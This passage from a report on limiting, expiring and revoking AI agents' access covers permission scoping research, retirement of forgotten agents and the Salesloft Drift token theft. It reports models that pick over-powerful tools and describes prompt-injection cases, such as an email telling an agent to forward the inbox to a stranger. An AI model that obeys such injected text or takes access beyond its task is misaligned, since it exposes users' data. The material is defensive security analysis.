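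According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), even the restricted version of Python that CaMeL uses has features that make it hard to prove where information can go. The paper recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

### Standing permission or permission for each task

Issuing a new permission for every task is a burden when tasks are small and frequent. An agent that checks an inbox every five minutes would need 288 permissions a day. A standing permission avoids this but stays available between tasks, when it isn't needed.

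*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that oversight should vary with characteristics of the task, including how serious a failure would be, how long the task lasts, how sensitive its information is and whether anyone can undo the result. It calls for stricter control over sending an external email or deleting a database than over writing a draft.

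For permissions, this favours standing access for frequent, low-stakes, reversible work and task-by-task access for the rest. The dinner agent could keep its access to the user's free and busy times but need new permission for each payment.

A task can seem low-risk by one characteristic and high-risk by another. Reading a medical letter changes nothing in the mailbox, but the letter is sensitive and nobody can undo its disclosure to the agent's maker. Long tasks are also awkward, because an agent that spends two months planning a conference needs authority for that whole time, which is hard to distinguish from standing permission.

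Conditions offer a way between the two. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a June paper from Huawei, treat delegation as a contract whose terms the software checks at each request. In simplified form, an agent may act on a document only if all of these are true:

- The organisation's existing rules allow the action.
- A delegation to this agent is in force, and its conditions hold at that moment.
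- The document is within the delegation's scope.

Suppose an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while it is working inside the company network. The permission lasts, but it has no effect anywhere else. An ordinary token's contents, by contrast, stay fixed once the server has issued it. If the agent delegates to a second agent and that one to a third, the scope has to narrow along the way:

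S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ S₃

Ibrahim and Li mostly define scope by resources, as in "edit proposals but not budgets", because nobody can list in advance every action an agent might take. Their rules work on top of a company's existing permissions, so the company doesn't have to rewrite those permissions. They support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on artificial data, but a company can't use either to check whether it has put the right documents in the scope. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a system that reduces an agent's authority during a task when conditions change, but has tested it only in a simulated trading setting.

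### An ordinary request doesn't settle the scope

All of this depends on setting the right limits in step 2 from the user's words, which can leave out a lot, as the dinner request showed. Limits that are too narrow keep the agent from finishing the task, and limits that are too broad bring back most of the original risk.

A single policy can be both too strict and too permissive. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user, Alice, who asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. Conseca's model let the agent send mail from Alice to work addresses only if the subject line contained "urgent". The agent couldn't reply to an urgent email headed "Server down", but it could send a confidential file to anyone at the company by putting "urgent" in the subject.

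Sometimes no available permission is narrow enough for the task. Veski and colleagues call deriving perfectly minimal permissions from arbitrary requests "inherently intractable". In their example, a user asks for the average salary of a project's developers, but the personnel system can't return an average, so the agent has to read individual salaries. They attach the user's question to the token and have a model look for suspicious requests, such as one for the chief executive's pay. This may catch some misuse, but it relies on the kind of fallible judgement that the token was supposed to replace.

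There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where two sets are each just enough for the task and neither contains the other. In an invented calendar example, a plan might work with either two scopes that together allow seven read-only calls or one scope that allows five calls, including one that deletes events. A solver that minimizes the number of allowed calls would choose the second option, but most users would surely prefer the first. MiniScope lets developers change how much each permission counts, but someone then has to decide how many extra reads are as bad as one deletion.

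An agent's access depends on the plan it chooses as well as on how carefully permissions are matched to that plan. The dinner agent could find a free evening by requesting only busy times or by reading every calendar entry. If it submits the second plan, even a perfect solver will calculate that the agent needs access to every entry. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for an adequate plan that works with the permissions they already have, and to ask for more only if they can't find one.

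Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do a task unless they are told to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the reviewers of one benchmark, ToolPrivBench, discarded cases where it was unclear which tool had more privilege, so real work may be harder to judge than such tests.

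One approach is to start with narrow permissions and request more when necessary, as the Model Context Protocol recommends and as MiniScope and Progent do. This fixes limits that are too narrow, but somebody has to judge each request. In Progent's main example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary on Slack, so the agent needs permission to post there. Another email then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both requests arrive by email, and both would expand the agent's permissions. Progent's solver can detect the expansions but can't determine that the user wants only the Slack message, and a tired user may approve both.

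More information would help the policy-writing model choose better limits, but an attacker may have written some of it. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca can't predict which actions to allow for a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email" without reading the email. CaMeL's planner would have the same difficulty, since it has to write the program before reading the email. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting outside information settle choices within a permission but never extend the permission. The agent could then use a restaurant's page to find out which tables are free, but nothing on the page could raise the $60 limit.

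People can also set a limit on permissions that no model may exceed. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a limit for each job role, a classifier that narrows it for the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. If the classifier errs, the agent still can't exceed the limit for its role. But that limit has to allow every task in the role, so an error could still expose a lot.

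All of these replies still require trusting whatever writes the limits. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca for assuming that its policy-writing model is safe. The paper adds that a hijacked agent could work out what the policy allows and reach a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. In CapScope, hostile text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the sub-agent receives.

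Even good limits may not reach the provider. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the software turns this policy into a token that gives general permission to send mail, the provider will accept a message to anyone. Another check then has to enforce the limits on recipient and content before the request reaches the provider.

### What products offer today

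Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks each call and its arguments against the agent's authority before running it. An agent with a payment tool can therefore try to pay anyone any amount unless the developer has added a check. Shi and colleagues added such checks by connecting Progent to LangChain and to OpenAI's Agents SDK.

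OpenAI's business products go further by limiting the arguments an agent can use, through the approved-domain rule for email and builders' constraints on workspace agents. A person sets these limits in advance, though, and they stay the same from one task to the next.

Okta sells software that limits which tools an agent sees based on the user it is working for. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* presents this partly as a way to cut costs, because a model that sees fewer tools has less text to process. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that agents without a managed identity and narrow roles can reach data nobody meant them to have. People also set these roles before the agent knows its task.

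In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that even fixed limits on ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors were often loose. Six connectors requested more access than their tools needed. The scopes for ChatGPT's Gmail connector covered 50 kinds of call when 32 would have been enough, and those for its calendar connector covered 12 when 5 would have been enough. Connectors change often, so these numbers may be out of date, but anyone can check a connector by comparing its consent screen with its list of actions.

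The papers on MiniScope, Progent, Conseca, CapScope and CAPMAS describe research prototypes, and CaMeL began as a research design. Macaroons are easier to adopt because free software for them already exists, but the services the agent connects to have to accept them or sit behind a proxy.

The operations manager can do much of this by hand when the work repeats. Her invoice agent does the same job every night, so she can decide once that it may read unpaid invoices and write only to the customers who owe them, and then look for settings that enforce this. An assistant that books a dinner and then edits a contract needs new limits for each task, and so far only the research systems try to choose them automatically.

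## Ending tasks and withdrawing access

The operations manager's invoice agent may keep its access long after she stops needing it, and the limits on it apply for as long as it has that access. She can end the arrangement in several ways, from closing a window to revoking a grant at the mail provider, but most of them stop less than users probably expect.

### What each ending stops

| Ending | What it stops | What can continue |
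|---|---|---|
| Closing the window or app | Claude's access to files and programs on that computer | A cloud session and its ordinary connectors |
| Deleting the thread | The Claude session, along with the file copies it fetched | The account's connectors |
| Cancelling or pausing the schedule | Future runs | The grant, and possibly a run already under way |
| Changing an app permission | At a stricter level, some actions without a prompt | The connection and the grant behind it |
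| Disconnecting the account | The assistant's future access through that account | Copied data, other connected accounts, and possibly a link at the provider |
| Revoking at the provider | Use of that grant, though some providers accept an existing access token until it expires | Other grants, API keys and copied data |
| The vendor retiring the product | New work in the product | Grants at other companies, until someone revokes them |

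Deleting a thread does little to limit the agent's access because connectors usually belong to the account. Claude's connectors stay linked across sessions and devices, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

Changing a permission in ChatGPT doesn't revoke the access the provider has granted, so a user who wants to withdraw access has to disconnect the account. Disconnecting stops future access through that account, but OpenAI notes that the provider may have its own control for unlinking accounts. Using both is worthwhile because only the provider can refuse a token that a thief has copied.

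Gemini Spark has two Stop buttons with different effects. The one in the Chrome side panel stops the browsing, but Gemini then tries to continue the task, perhaps with a remote browser or another tool. To cancel the whole task, according to Google, the user has to press Stop in Spark's own text box. Neither button helps much if the user is offline when a scheduled task runs.

Turning Spark off pauses its schedules, and they resume automatically when the user turns it on again. Someone who turns Spark off to stop a faulty schedule, then turns it on months later for something else, will restart the faulty schedule. Cancelling the subscription also pauses schedules, but tasks already in progress will finish.

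### A scheduled task that moved to the cloud

A vendor can also change a product so that the way users have come to rely on to stop a task no longer works. Scheduled Claude Cowork tasks used to run only while the desktop app was open, so closing the laptop reliably stopped them. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic moved existing scheduled tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans to the cloud, where they run even when none of the user's devices are online. The move required no setup from users, and they can't switch back.

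Suppose a freelancer set up a task on her laptop to read a folder of receipts every Friday and email her accountant a summary. Before the change, if she closed the laptop for a two-week holiday, the accountant received nothing until she returned. Now the task runs on both Fridays. While the desktop app is closed, the task can send email but can't open the receipts, so the accountant might get a summary that leaves out the latest ones.

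For many people the change is an improvement, because scheduled tasks now run even when their laptop is asleep. But the freelancer has to pause or delete the schedule to stop it, and she may not realise this. Anthropic shows a notice in the desktop app to people who had chosen to run Cowork only on their computer. Ordinary tasks already under way stayed on the computer, each with a banner, so for a while she could have one task that stops when the laptop does and another that keeps running. If she wants new work to run only on her computer, Anthropic directs her to Claude Code.

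### How threads and agents are left behind

An abandoned thread is a conversation or task that its user no longer follows but that still has a schedule, memory or access, such as the freelancer's Friday task if she forgets about it. An orphaned agent still works but no longer has a responsible owner, as when an employee builds a similar agent for a team and then resigns. One can turn into the other.

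Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 65.4% of agentic chatbots have never been used, although their access remains active. The company uses the term for chatbots, such as custom GPTs, that can reach an organisation's systems or data. Many of the unused ones probably started as trials. For example, someone might build a chatbot to see whether it can answer questions about sales, connect it to the customer database, then lose interest and never disconnect it.

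The figure comes from the environments of Token Security's customers. The company, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, doesn't say how many chatbots or customers it counted, when it counted them or how it detected use. A chatbot built the day before the count would presumably qualify as never used. The figure is reasonable evidence that unused chatbots with live access are common among Token Security's customers, but it doesn't establish a rate for companies in general.

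It also reports that 51% of the external actions it found in these chatbots used a hard-coded credential, meaning somebody had pasted in a fixed key instead of using OAuth. There may then be no connected account to disconnect, so to withdraw access, somebody has to find the key and cancel it at the provider.

In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, said many organisations treat agents as "disposable productivity experiments". A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 IT and security professionals partly supports him, since only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. But Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it isn't independent confirmation.

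Scheduled tasks are easy to forget because they need no attention while they work. An agent may keep reading the same accounts every week to produce a report that goes to a mail folder nobody opens.

When an employee leaves and her account is closed, an agent that works through her mailbox will probably break, and somebody will notice. But an agent with a service account or a fixed key can keep running with nobody responsible for it. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes an auditor's question about an agent that read customer data on day 45, although its task had ended on day 10 and its user had left on day 30. Replying that the OAuth token was valid for 90 days would explain how the agent got in, but not why it still had access.

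A product can also end before the permissions users granted it do, as when OpenAI closed Atlas after ten months. In June 2025 Context AI released an office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026 it found an intruder in its cloud servers and shut them down to retire the product. In April, according to its *Security Update* (2026), Context AI learned that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

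Vercel (2026) confirms that its incident began with the compromise of Context.ai, an AI tool that an employee used. Neither company says how old the access grant was or whether the employee still used the product, so the grant may or may not have been forgotten. The incident is still relevant to retired products because closing a vendor's servers can't recall a token that someone has already copied. In April, after the shutdown, Vercel urged Google Workspace administrators to check for the app immediately.

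### The Salesloft Drift theft

The theft of tokens from Drift in 2025 affected far more organisations. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent, which businesses put on their websites and connect to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attackers needed only the access that customers had given Drift, and the AI itself made no error.

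In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the data theft from August 8 to at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens and refresh tokens, which let access continue without the user. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported that Google was aware of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

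Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company, published a timeline of the attack on its records. The attacker first logged in on August 12 and spent several days exploring. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked access three days later, and Cloudflare didn't hear about the problem until August 23.

Kolhe, who leads AI agent products at Okta, presents the theft as a failure to expire old credentials and says many of the tokens were months old. Salesloft's and Google's accounts don't give the tokens' ages, but they show that the tokens worked for at least ten days on the attackers' computers, with no customer present. That is a good reason to limit how long access lasts, but expiring unused grants wouldn't have protected Cloudflare, which was using Drift on its website at the time.

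Restricting where the tokens worked might have been more effective. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known set of internet addresses, so Salesforce could in principle have refused tokens sent from any other address. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions.

Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each provider. The attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, which Larsen and colleagues confirmed only on August 28, eight days after the revocation at Salesforce.

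Revoking access couldn't recover the stolen text, some of which contained other credentials. Cloudflare searched its support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers may have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced all of them, though it had seen no suspicious use.

### What expiry saves and what it breaks

The simplest remedy for forgotten access is to make it expire by default. Suppose a company has 30 people, each of whom connects an assistant to 4 accounts, and they forget a quarter of the 120 grants. One grant that stays open for one day counts as a grant-day. Over 180 days, the forgotten grants add up to:

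30 × 180 = 5,400 grant-days

If each grant expires 14 days after its owner stops using it, the total is:

30 × 14 = 420 grant-days

That is a reduction of 92%. The numbers are invented, and the 92% depends on nobody removing a forgotten grant for the whole 180 days if there is no expiry rule. Kolhe cites a figure from the security organisation OWASP that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. With that average, the 30 grants would produce 1,410 grant-days without an expiry rule, and the 14-day rule would cut that total by 70%.

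The cost falls on the other 90 grants, which people still use. If somebody has to renew each one by hand at the end of every period, the choice looks like this:

| Expiry period | Grant-days from forgotten grants | Renewals of grants in use |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 420 | 1,080 |
| 30 days | 900 | 450 |
| 60 days | 1,800 | 180 |
| 90 days | 2,700 | 90 |
| None | 5,400 | 0 |

If people missed 5% of the renewals, the 14-day rule would interrupt 54 tasks in six months and the 60-day rule would interrupt 9. Some interruptions hardly matter, but a lapsed connection could stop a payroll job the night before payday. Each person would also get 36 renewal requests under the 14-day rule, and might approve them as carelessly as they approve other frequent prompts.

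Counting grant-days also gives every grant equal weight, though a day of access to payroll could do more harm than months of access to someone's busy times. Powerful grants should expire sooner. A company could exempt a few critical jobs if a named person reviews them on a fixed date.

Software could avoid most manual renewals by extending a grant whenever a person opens the task's report, answers the agent's question or changes its instructions. These actions are better evidence that someone still wants the task than the agent's own activity, since a nightly task uses its grant whether or not anyone wants the result. A rule that counted any activity would renew an abandoned task forever, and would also extend a grant when a thief used a stolen token. If a job is supposed to run without human involvement, its owner would have to confirm it from time to time.

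When access is about to lapse, the software should warn the owner. If she doesn't respond, it should pause the agent and keep its instructions, so that if she still needs the agent, she only has to sign in again rather than rebuild it.

The inventory's owner column should also name a successor, who gets the warnings if the owner has left. Before an employee's last day, the successor should decide whether each of the employee's agents continues. If one does, the successor should connect a suitable account to it, and the company should revoke the old grant. Otherwise the agent will still work through the old owner's mailbox, even though it officially has a new owner.

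### Telling every service at once

If Dan leaves the company, its sign-in system may block him within minutes while an assistant's connection to his files keeps working. Shared revocation signals are meant to prevent this. Shajari notes that one standard for them, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, lets cooperating services exchange security events and reduce access in response. The sign-in system could send a signal that Dan's account had closed, and the file provider could then revoke the access he had granted.

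Faster signals would help many companies. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI*, 24% of organisations took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure. But a signal reaches only the services that support it, and somebody has to detect the problem first. With a signal, Cloudflare would have learned of Salesloft's revocation three days earlier, still three days after the theft.

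### When a shared agent should keep its access

Some agents receive authority from more than one place, so withdrawing one delegation doesn't necessarily mean that the agent should stop. Suppose the manager authorises a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Both let a records agent look up customers, and the records agent passes some work to a mail agent:

```
             ┌──> scheduling agent ──┐
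manager ─────┤                       ├──> records agent ──> mail agent
             └──> billing agent ─────┘
```

The manager then withdraws the scheduling agent's delegation to the records agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should lose access only if every path to it from the source of authority used the withdrawn delegation. In symbols, the agents that lose access are:

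T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the whole graph, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from the manager by following the arrows. The backslash means "without". All four agents are reachable before the withdrawal, and they remain reachable afterwards because the billing agent provides another path to the last two. T(e) is therefore empty, and no agent loses access.

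Software that cuts off everything downstream of a withdrawn delegation would have stopped the records and mail agents in the middle of the billing work. But if another company runs the mail agent and the manager withdraws both delegations to the records agent, a clean-up limited to her own company will wrongly leave the mail agent running.

Agents can wrongly keep their access when two delegations are withdrawn at once. If the software checks each withdrawal separately, the other delegation still provides a path each time, so no one loses access. The software has to remove both delegations before it looks for surviving paths. In almost 40,000 tests on random graphs, separate checks missed at least one agent that should have lost access about 21% of the time.

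Liu and colleagues also replayed recorded runs of 25 workflow setups. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA kept the agent working, while the ordinary downstream cut-off stopped it. This result follows almost directly from the rule, so it shows that the software applies the rule correctly. It doesn't show how often real companies have shared agents, because the researchers designed the workloads.

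The rule also assumes that any one delegation path is enough for access. If the company wants both the scheduling and billing agents to agree before anyone looks up a customer, withdrawing either delegation should end the access. The calculation also needs repeating for each permission, since the billing agent may have authorised less than the scheduling agent did. If the manager suspects that someone has hijacked the records agent, she should revoke that agent, whatever paths lead to it. VERA works out who should lose access but leaves other software to communicate the result.

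### Authority that shrinks with its evidence

In all these cases a person decides to withdraw access or lets it lapse. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), from November 2026, also reduces an agent's authority when the evidence that justified it no longer applies. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if:

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, and ∧ means "and". Applied to the invoice agent, the system might work like this:

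1. The manager sets a ceiling: the agent may send reminders for up to $5,000 without asking.
2. She tests it on 50 old invoices and finds no wrong amounts. Under the company's policy, this result is enough for the agent to use its full authority.
3. The vendor replaces the model behind the agent. The test result is still genuine, so it is valid, but it describes a different model and is no longer applicable.
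4. The agent's authority shrinks to writing drafts. If she repeats the test successfully, the authority returns, but never above the ceiling.

Actions already in a queue when an agent's authority changes need separate treatment. ACCA gives each state of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch, which rises whenever that authority changes. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order gets approval under epoch 41 and joins a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. Because the order still has the old number, the software that submits orders refuses it until it gets fresh approval.

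Ordinary revocation can miss activity and data left over from a task. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent may continue after its parent agent has changed the plan, a cached result may remain after the assistant loses access to its source, and a retry may repeat an action whose outcome is unknown.

ACCA's protection depends on somebody recording which evidence relies on which conditions, and on the software detecting when those conditions change. If the vendor replaces the model without telling anyone, the epoch stays the same. The system could also be too cautious: if the model is updated often, the manager might have to repeat her test every few weeks or accept an agent that mostly writes drafts. Simulated trading tests can't measure how disruptive this would be in ordinary office work.

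### Removing an agent in a safe order

If someone deletes an agent first, the record of what it could reach may disappear while its credentials still work. A safer order for a routine retirement is:

1. List the agent's schedules, triggers, connected accounts, keys and sub-agents. If nobody knows who owns it, the logs may show who created it.
2. Pause its schedules and triggers, let current work finish or cancel it, and clear anything waiting in a queue.
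3. Disconnect its accounts in the assistant, then revoke the grants and keys at each provider. For a shared sub-agent, check for other valid delegations first.
4. Replace any passwords or keys that the agent could read, if they might have leaked.
5. Delete the agent, its threads and its stored files, keeping the logs.
6. Check the providers' lists of connected apps, and look for activity after the next scheduled run would have started.

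After its own incident, Vercel told customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting their projects or accounts, because the secrets might still give access to live systems. This advice supports putting step 4 before step 5.

During an attack, step 3 should come first, even if it interrupts useful work. A thief with a copied token doesn't need the agent's schedule, so pausing the schedule first would give the thief more time. Once Cloudflare had begun its full response, it disabled Drift's user account, revoked the integration's identifier and secrets, and removed all of Salesloft's software and browser extensions. It also disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce, then reconnected them one at a time with new secrets.
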